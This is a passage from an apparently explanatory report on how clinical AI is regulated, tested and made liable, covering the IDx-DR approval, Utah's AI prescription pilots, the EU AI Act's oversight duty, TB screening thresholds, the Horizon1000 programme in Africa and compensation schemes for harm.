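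As a result, a narrow program with published accuracy figures may face more scrutiny than a general chatbot that nobody has tested on local patients. A disclaimer doesn't always exempt the chatbot, because a regulator can also look at how the company advertises it. If the company promoted it as a way to diagnose children's fevers, the company would find it much harder to argue that the chatbot had no medical purpose.

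When someone builds a clinical tool on a general model, as Penda did with GPT-4o, the tool has a medical purpose. Its builder may then have to satisfy the device regulator without controlling the model. If the supplier replaces the model, the builder may have to show again that the tool is safe.

Prescribing laws don't fill this gap. A chatbot can't sign a prescription, but where shops sell antibiotics without one, a patient may be able to buy them on the chatbot's advice alone.

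### The American approval of eye screening

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the autonomous eye-screening software IDx-DR. The authorisation removed the device-law obstacle for one product doing one job, and the conditions were narrow:

- The patient had to be at least 22 years old, with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.
- Staff had to use one particular model of camera, and the company had to provide training.
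- Patients with certain symptoms or past eye treatments, such as laser surgery, needed a specialist instead.
- The software could give only two results from usable photographs, which were to see an eye specialist or to have another screening in 12 months.

The software didn't diagnose other eye diseases or choose a treatment, so it didn't affect prescribing laws. Permission to sell it also didn't determine who would pay for it. In July 2026, the US government proposed a separate way for Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for older people, to pay for software that performs clinical services. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists AI for diabetic eye disease among the services the proposal covers.

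### Relying on someone else's approval

A small regulator can't repeat every foreign trial, so it makes sense to use the work of a larger one. South Africa's regulator, for example, has accepted proof of approval in places such as the United States or the European Union when it licenses companies to sell higher-risk devices. This can bring a good product to patients years earlier. But an approval covers particular patients, equipment and staff, and some of these will differ in the country that relies on it.

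| What the US approval of eye screening assumed | What may differ in a rural clinic elsewhere |
|---|---|
| One specified table-top camera | A cheaper or handheld camera |
| Trained staff who can retake poor photographs | One worker with a queue of patients |
| Patients in American primary care | People who have never had an eye check and may have more advanced disease |
| A specialist for everyone who tests positive | A specialist a day's travel away, or none |
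| Another screening in a year | A screening van that may not return |

The second column describes real risks, as the Indian house-to-house survey with handheld cameras showed.

Regulators can also approve software that measures the wrong thing. allAfrica describes an American algorithm that used past spending on health care to estimate how ill patients were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so the algorithm rated them as less ill. It could have predicted spending perfectly and still been unfair. A regulator elsewhere would have to check what the algorithm was predicting as well as whether its predictions were accurate.

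A regulator could accept the foreign review of the software and test locally only what has changed. If the eye software's sensitivity is 87%, a test on 200 people who need a specialist would measure it to within about five percentage points. The regulator would have to screen about 2,000 people with diabetes to find those 200 if one in ten needs a specialist. That is a substantial study, but much less work than developing and approving the software from the beginning.

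Regulators may not have enough staff for even this. Testing an LLM takes software engineers and statisticians as well as clinicians, and the number that African regulators employ isn't well documented. WHO has given the regulators of Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa good ratings, but for overseeing medicines or vaccines, which requires different skills. The Tony Blair Institute complains that approval can be slow and unclear, and that many procedures suit unchanging devices better than AI that changes after approval. Every country that sets its own requirements also adds to a developer's costs, so neighbouring countries might do better to share one testing team.

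### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Since 2024, the AI office of the US state of Utah has been able to temporarily suspend enforcement of particular rules, including licensing rules, for individual companies. In January 2026, the office and the state's licensing division let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written.

The patient proves her identity and names the medicine she wants renewed. The software checks a national pharmacy database for the earlier prescription, then asks about side effects and changes in her health. It either proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to one of the company's doctors. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, excluding injections, controlled substances and medicines that need routine blood tests.

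The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, and either side can end it at any time. Doctronic must send monthly reports, tell patients they are dealing with AI, and explain how to complain. The waiver doesn't affect patients' right to sue.

The pilot reduces oversight in stages. Doctors review the software's decisions for the first 250 patients, and would later check 10% of cases and finally a random sample, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Renewals outside those samples would be unsupervised. But seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia,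 de hol az orvos?* (2026) described the same arrangement in October. The published results therefore all come from supervised use.

The table converts the results from the first five months into numbers per 100 requests.

| Software's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72 | 66 | 6, wanting more information |
| Pass the patient to a doctor | 28 | 19 | 9, thinking this too cautious |

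A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information before a renewal. At least one of the two approved 97% of the proposed renewals. This figure is biased in the software's favor, because nobody published a second opinion on the 66 cases in which the first doctor agreed with the software.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI did not find out that a woman taking enalapril was pregnant, the doctor reviewing its notes might miss it too. Utah has started an independent review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. But doctors had checked every renewal, so this shows little about how safe the AI would be without them. The office also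 had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

### What Utah's doctors objected to

The head of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that the board had learned of the pilot from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription involves checking for side effects and new drug interactions, and deciding whether the dose is still right. The state refused, but later set up a joint working group with the board.

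Much of the dispute concerns information the software lacks. The pharmacy database lists the medicines a patient has collected, but not her blood tests, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals often rely on equally little information. Utah's pharmacists, for instance, may give an emergency refill from their own records without asking a doctor. The office admits the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist meets the patient and because missing information matters most in the long-term illnesses the pilot covers.

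In line with the comparative-risk argument, the office recommended asking patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, while letting them decline both. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so requiring access to every patient's full record would shut out some of the people who have most trouble getting a prescription renewed.

The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for others, such as questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners. Clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before the launch, but board members still found problems afterwards. Utah eventually dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A poorer country's regulator may not have a second group of specialists to catch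 problems the first group missed.

The state can't waive federal law. Doctronic's founders regard their software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects care. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the founders wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That allows the pilot to continue without settling whether the software needs federal approval.

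### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them each week. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

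The app would make unsupervised decisions from the 101st patient only if the state approves the change, physicians agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app misses no patient who should have gone straight to a physician. An app could meet the last condition and still miss many such patients later. If 10 of the first 100 patients needed a physician and the app caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Accepting that uncertainty is sensible for acne creams, because their side effects are usually mild.

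Utah's staged approach would suit a poorer country better than the systems Utah uses. Doctronic depends on a pharmacy database and on doctors to see the 28 in 100 patients it doesn't handle, and a rural dispensary in Tanzania may have neither. A ministry there could still follow the same stages for a low-risk drug, with a clinician checking every case at first and fewer cases as the evidence improved. The ministry would need clinicians for the first stage and, in later stages, for patients the software didn't handle.

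### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Most medical AI that needs approval from an outside body under European device law counts as high-risk. This requirement doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices, because the Act takes effect in stages.

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

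The article doesn't explicitly require a clinician to approve every output, though some legal scholars read it as requiring a medical expert in the loop. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces, it does generally require two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Because lawmakers spelled out a case-by-case check there and not for medicine, it might be enough for a radiologist to monitor X-ray software and be able to stop it. European courts haven't settled the question.

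The Act reaches some activity outside Europe, but it mostly follows the market and the user. Suppose a German company makes software that reads chest X-rays:

- If it sells the software in Germany, the Act applies to those sales, and would apply equally to a Kenyan company selling there.
- If it sells the software only to clinics in Tanzania, which use the results there, the Act's oversight duty appears not to apply.
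- If a hospital in France runs the software on X-rays sent from Senegal, the Act applies because the hospital is in the EU.
- If a Kenyan centre uses it to read X-rays for a hospital in Germany, the Act applies because the results are used in the EU.

A company that sells one version everywhere may still give the Tanzanian clinic the screens and override button it designed for Europe, but the clinic won't automatically get the trained person a European hospital would have to assign to use them. If Tanzania relied on the European approval, its own law would have to specify who that person should be, or what should happen when no such person is available.

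## Who sets the standards and who answers for harm

Most countries' laws require a medical product to be safe and effective. They seldom specify how accurate an AI system must be in a rural clinic, or when the clinic must stop using it. A company, a donor or a project manager often decides these things instead.

### Six choices in every standard

Setting a standard for an AI system involves at least six choices: what task it may do, what care to compare it with, how many mistakes are acceptable, where to set the threshold, how to test it locally before use, and what would force its withdrawal. The table shows who usually makes these choices for software that reads X-rays for TB and for AI Consult, the LLM tool that advises clinical officers at Penda Health in Nairobi.

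| Choice | TB software | Penda's LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Task | WHO recommends it, and health ministries adopt it | Penda, within the limits of licensing law |
| Comparison | WHO, which chose human readers | The researchers who designed each trial |
| Acceptable error rate | WHO, through minimum targets | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Threshold | The developer suggests one, and programme staff can change it | Penda, through its instructions to the model |
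| Local test before use | The TB programme or its donor, if anyone | Penda, with outside researchers |
| Event that forces withdrawal | Seldom fixed in advance; a regulator can order a recall | None published; Penda can switch the tool off |

Regulators and professional councils have legal powers, but they make few of these choices. A device regulator decides whether a company may sell the software, and usually leaves the daily settings to others. A professional council, such as the one that licenses Kenya's clinical officers, can discipline an officer who ignores a valid alert, but it has no authority over the company that wrote the software.

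The choice of comparison can make a system look better than it is. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports that an AI system for tracking feverish illness in four Ugandan districts agreed closely with Village Health Teams, the country's community health workers. This agreement is reassuring if the workers are usually right. But if they were right for 70% of patients on some yes-or-no question, and the software agreed with them on 90%, the software's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Before letting software replace the workers' judgment, a ministry would have to compare both with something more reliable, such as a laboratory test.

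For an LLM that advises on any complaint, a ministry could set separate limits for a few dangerous mistakes, such as sending home a child who can't drink, instead of a single acceptable error rate. A single rate would mean little because a needless vitamin tablet and a missed case of meningitis would count equally. Utah sets a separate limit on missed referrals for its acne app.

### Five more cases or 1,985 fewer tests

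Much can depend on the TB threshold, a setting that few patients have heard of. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB, and can run its software at either of two thresholds. Everyone the software flags has a sputum test. The last two rows use the sputum test's accuracy figures from the earlier example of 1,000 people, and again assume that the test's errors are unrelated to the software's.

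| | Lower threshold (95% sensitivity, 60% specificity) | Higher threshold (90% sensitivity, 80% specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB whom the software flags | 95 | 90 |
| People without TB whom it flags | 3,960 | 1,980 |
| Sputum tests needed | 4,055 | 2,070 |
| People with TB who test positive | 81 | 77 |
| People without TB who test positive | 95 | 48 |

The lower threshold finds five more cases but requires 1,985 more tests, or 397 per additional case. The sputum test then misses one of the five and gives a false positive result to about 48 more healthy people, who could spend months on TB drugs unless somebody repeats the test. At the lower threshold, more than half of those who test positive don't have TB.

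The better threshold depends on what the programme is short of. If it has plenty of tests but can X-ray only 10,000 people, the lower threshold finds more of the people who are sick. If it can afford only 4,055 tests but has spare X-ray capacity, the higher threshold lets it screen about 19,600 people and flag 176 cases instead of 95.

The lower threshold would fall short of WHO's pre-2025 minimum for specificity. But WHO doesn't set one score for every country, because the same score can give different results in different populations. In 2021, WHO and TDR, a tropical disease research programme it hosts, published a toolkit to help programmes choose their own thresholds using local data.

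The developer often supplies a default threshold, and a programme without the time or data for a local study may keep it. Staff in Tondo instead set the threshold to match the radiologists' referral rate. That was a sensible way to keep the laboratory's workload steady, but it carried over whatever balance the radiologists had struck between missed cases and needless tests. Most national programmes seem to have no public record of who chose the threshold or why.

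The national TB programme is best placed to set the threshold, because it has to pay for the tests and also treat the people whom screening misses. Other parties bear only some of these consequences. A donor that judges a project by the number of cases found has a reason to prefer a low threshold if the ministry pays for the tests, while a laboratory manager with a backlog has a reason to prefer a high one. The national programme could set a permitted range, let districts choose within it, and publish its reasons. People who have had TB should also have a say, because their old scars often trigger a flag and they would therefore undergo many of the unnecessary tests.

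### How bad is bad enough to switch it off?

A rule for withdrawing a system also needs a threshold. In the earlier example of 100 dispensaries, a faulty update raised the share of severely ill children wrongly sent home from 10% to 30%. Suppose the ministry reviews the advice slips of severely ill children who reach the district hospital, in batches of 20, and suspends the software if it sent home more than a set number of the children in a batch.

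| Suspend the software if it sent home | Chance of suspending it when nothing is wrong | Chance of suspending it after the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more of the 20 | 13% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 58% |

A company that loses income during a suspension would probably prefer the last rule, and many parents would prefer the first. But needless suspensions also harm children if the dispensaries have nobody to take over from the software. If the hospital checks ten groups of 20 a year, even the middle rule has about a 36% chance of suspending sound software at least once.

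Such a rule is easier to agree on before the software goes into use, while the company still wants the contract and no official has publicly defended the software. An agreement with communities that can suspend a system would need the same kind of rule. Without one, a few widely reported deaths might decide whether the system is suspended.

### Who decides in Horizon1000

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, which OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes as a pilot to help African countries use AI for primary care. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. GeekWire reports the sum as "up to" $50 million, so the commitment is at most $50,000 per clinic, some of it in technology instead of cash.

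The programme starts in Rwanda, where officials planned to test AI in more than 50 clinics. Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow, according to Medical Device Network's *Gates Foundation and OpenAI forge $50m AI health partnership in Africa*.

OpenAI provides the technology and expertise for the programme, and the Gates Foundation oversees the work with African governments, according to Zawya's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* (2026). The tools are supposed to give medical information that matches national guidelines, which would leave much of the medical content to health ministries. But in their public announcements, the partners don't explain who will select the tools, who will write the tests they must pass, or who can order a clinic to stop using one.

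All three parties could probably stop a tool. A ministry can remove it from public clinics, OpenAI can withdraw the model, and the foundation can end the funding. But none of them seems to have said publicly what result would require it to do so.

In clinics, Horizon1000 is a decision-support programme. Andrew Muhire of Rwanda's health ministry said the technology should strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it, according to the Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics* (2026) adds that trained professionals will make the final diagnoses and treatment decisions. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, also wants decision support for the country's community health workers, many of whom couldn't judge a difficult recommendation. Bill Gates wants tools in people's homes too, and the partners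 would need a different standard for those because there may be no health worker there to support.

Critics expect technology companies and donors to have most of the influence. TechTrendsKE writes in *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems*, "Donors define priorities. Local institutions adapt around them." It also warns that a system is hard to remove once clinics have built their routines around it. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the program launched about a year after the United States closed USAID, its aid agency. A ministry that has just lost aid is in a weak position to refuse a donor's conditions. Rwanda may be better placed than most because it adopted a national AI policy in 2023 and has long experience of negotiating with technology companies.

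Gates replies that delay has usually left poor countries worse off. In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, he argues that people there shouldn't have to wait decades for new technology. In Rwanda in July 2026, he predicted that tools for health workers "will save many, many lives" (allAfrica, *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, 2026). The foundation's own trial at Penda's clinics doesn't yet support that prediction, because it found no clear reduction in treatment failures.

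Little information about progress is public. In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the deployment as a plan and gave no number of clinics reached. In September, the foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, with about 40% for health care, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). That announcement included no results from Horizon1000 either. The health share would be about eight times the programme's budget, so how Horizon1000 settles these questions could influence much larger projects.

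### Evaluators and a network of regulators

Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates the health information network HIFA, responded to the launch in a comment on *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*. He wants researchers to evaluate each part of Horizon1000 separately and rigorously. Separate evaluation makes sense because a tool that writes up notes could succeed while a triage tool in the same package harms patients.

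A separate programme, Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), pays for evaluations of this kind. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* invites proposals for locally led studies of AI tools in Africa and Asia. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, runs EVAH with the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi. Wellcome, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Gates Foundation fund the programme.

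EVAH's rules allow health ministries to take part in studies but don't give them a veto. J-PAL's *EVAH RFP FAQ* explains that every study needs a partner that delivers care, which can be a ministry, a public clinic, a charity or a private clinic. A company could therefore test its tool in private clinics without partnering with the ministry, though it would still need any approvals the country requires. J-PAL's *Application Guidelines* allow companies to apply, but the team must include evaluation experts.

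The Gates Foundation pays both to spread AI tools and to evaluate them. This doesn't make the evaluations biased, and the Penda trial, which it funded, reported a disappointing result. But funders also choose which questions to study. EVAH supports studies of tools that assist frontline workers, so those studies won't show whether software can safely make clinical decisions without supervision.

The organisation that tests a tool may also want to deploy it. PATH is running the silent trial in Rwanda partly to show the government that the tool PATH proposes to deploy is worth having. Such a trial can still produce unfavourable results, particularly if the ministry sets the pass mark before seeing them. FIND's evaluation of TB software for WHO was more independent because a separate group reviewed the results.

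A regulator that can't afford its own tests could learn from other countries. HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, runs a Global Regulatory Network through which regulators can warn each other about unsafe AI and compare how tools perform in use. Britain's device regulator became the first member in June 2025. HealthAI also aims to help countries set up their own bodies to check AI tools, and to keep a public directory of the tools that pass.

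For instance, if South Africa found that a TB program wrongly flagged most former patients, a warning through the network could spare Nigeria from having to discover this itself. But the network can't approve a product or order its withdrawal. A warning helps only if the regulator who receives it knows which clinics use the product and has the power to act.

HealthAI's chief executive, Ricardo Baptista Leite, argues in Bizcommunity's *The rise of AI in LMICs* that countries don't have to start from scratch because many already classify software as a medical device. He accepts that this leaves gaps for general-purpose models.

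### One missed case of sepsis

Suppose a mother brings her three-week-old son to a rural dispensary that a charity runs for the health ministry. He is feeding poorly and his temperature is 35.2°C, both of which can be signs of sepsis in a newborn. The ministry has certified the dispensary's software to decide such cases without a clinician. The assistant enters the facts correctly, but a company's faulty update the week before has left the software checking only for fever. It advises the mother to take her son home, and he dies the following night.

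There seems to be no reported court case about an unsupervised decision by clinical AI in a low-resource setting. General law and cases from other fields give some idea of what would happen if liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, fell on any one of five parties.

**The health worker.** The assistant is the easiest person to blame, because the mother met her and a disciplinary body may have power over her. She probably has no insurance and little money, so the family would get almost nothing. She had no way of knowing that the update was faulty. If she were held liable, other assistants would send every baby to hospital or stop using the software. A clinical officer who used the same software as decision support would be in a different position, because he could be expected to recognise the danger signs. A programme like Horizon1000, which promises that professionals will make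 the final decisions, also makes those professionals more likely to be held responsible for mistakes.

The developer could have prevented the death by testing the update on cases of low temperature. Some laws already hold companies liable without proof of negligence. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act does this for defective goods, including software. A European Union directive that applies from December 2026 does the same for defective software and lets a court presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove.

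Winning a case against a foreign company can be difficult. The company may have no office or assets in the country, or it may have gone out of business, as Babylon Health did in 2023 after running a large digital health service in Rwanda. A company can also use its contracts to limit its liability. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibit tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". If the charity had built its service on OpenAI's model and let the model decide alone, OpenAI could argue that the charity had broken those policies.

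Some developers accept liability. The company behind IDx-DR, an American eye-screening software, has said it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, wants all developers of autonomous medical AI to do the same. An insurer that may have to pay for mistakes also has a reason to check how a company tests its updates.

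One option is to hold the deploying organisation, here the charity, responsible. The family can find it easily, and it was already legally responsible for its employees. It chose the software and, if its contract allowed, could have tested each update on a set of known cases before using it with patients. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

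However, the charity may not have enough money, and a public health service would have to pay out of its budget for patient care. South Africa's provincial health departments already face very large negligence claims. The charity would be better protected if its contract required the company to repay it for harm caused by faults in the software. The family could then claim from an organisation it knows, and the company would bear most of the cost of its mistake. A small charity may be unable to get such terms from a large company, but a ministry or a donor buying for 1,000 clinics might succeed.

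**The certifying state.** The ministry certified the software and could have required the company to report updates before releasing them. The state would also still exist if the company failed. After a French maker of breast implants collapsed, women who had received its substandard implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified its quality system. A French appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021. A government is harder to sue than a private certifier, since many countries limit claims against regulators. Taxpayers would also pay any award, so an official who approved a bad update might lose nothing. But officials who feared blame might refuse good software too.

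Under **a no-fault fund**, the family would have to show that the software's decision caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidents since 1974, and it covers injuries from medical treatment, including some missed diagnoses. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX, the international programme that supplied vaccines, offered no-fault payments for serious vaccine injuries in 92 low- and middle-income economies, financed by a small levy on each dose.

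A fund could also compensate families who can't prove in court that a missed diagnosis caused a death. Suppose 20 of every 100 newborns with this kind of sepsis die even if treated at once, and 30 die if a missed diagnosis delays treatment by a day. The delay causes 10 of the 30 deaths, but nobody can tell which 10, so the chance that it caused any particular death is one in three. Courts in many countries require a family to show that this chance is above 50%, so all 30 families would lose. A fund could instead pay each family a third of the full amount.

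### What a fund would cost

Suppose software makes a million decisions a year, one in 10,000 causes harm that qualifies for payment, and the average payment is $5,000. The fund would need $500,000 a year, or 50 cents per decision, before administrative costs. With these invented figures, compensation per decision would cost about 150 times as much as an LLM's answer did in the Rwandan question study, but far less than a general practitioner's answer.

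If every company paid the same 50 cents, none would save money by making fewer mistakes. The fund could charge more for software that led to more claims, or recover its payments from careless companies. It would also need to send details of each claim to the regulator, because a family that is paid quickly has less reason to investigate what went wrong.

A fund matters most for people who use AI at home. A mother who asks a general-purpose chatbot about her baby has no clinic or charity to claim from, and no ministry has certified the advice. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the past year, whichever is greater. A court might not enforce that limit if her child died, but she would first have to sue a company on another continent.
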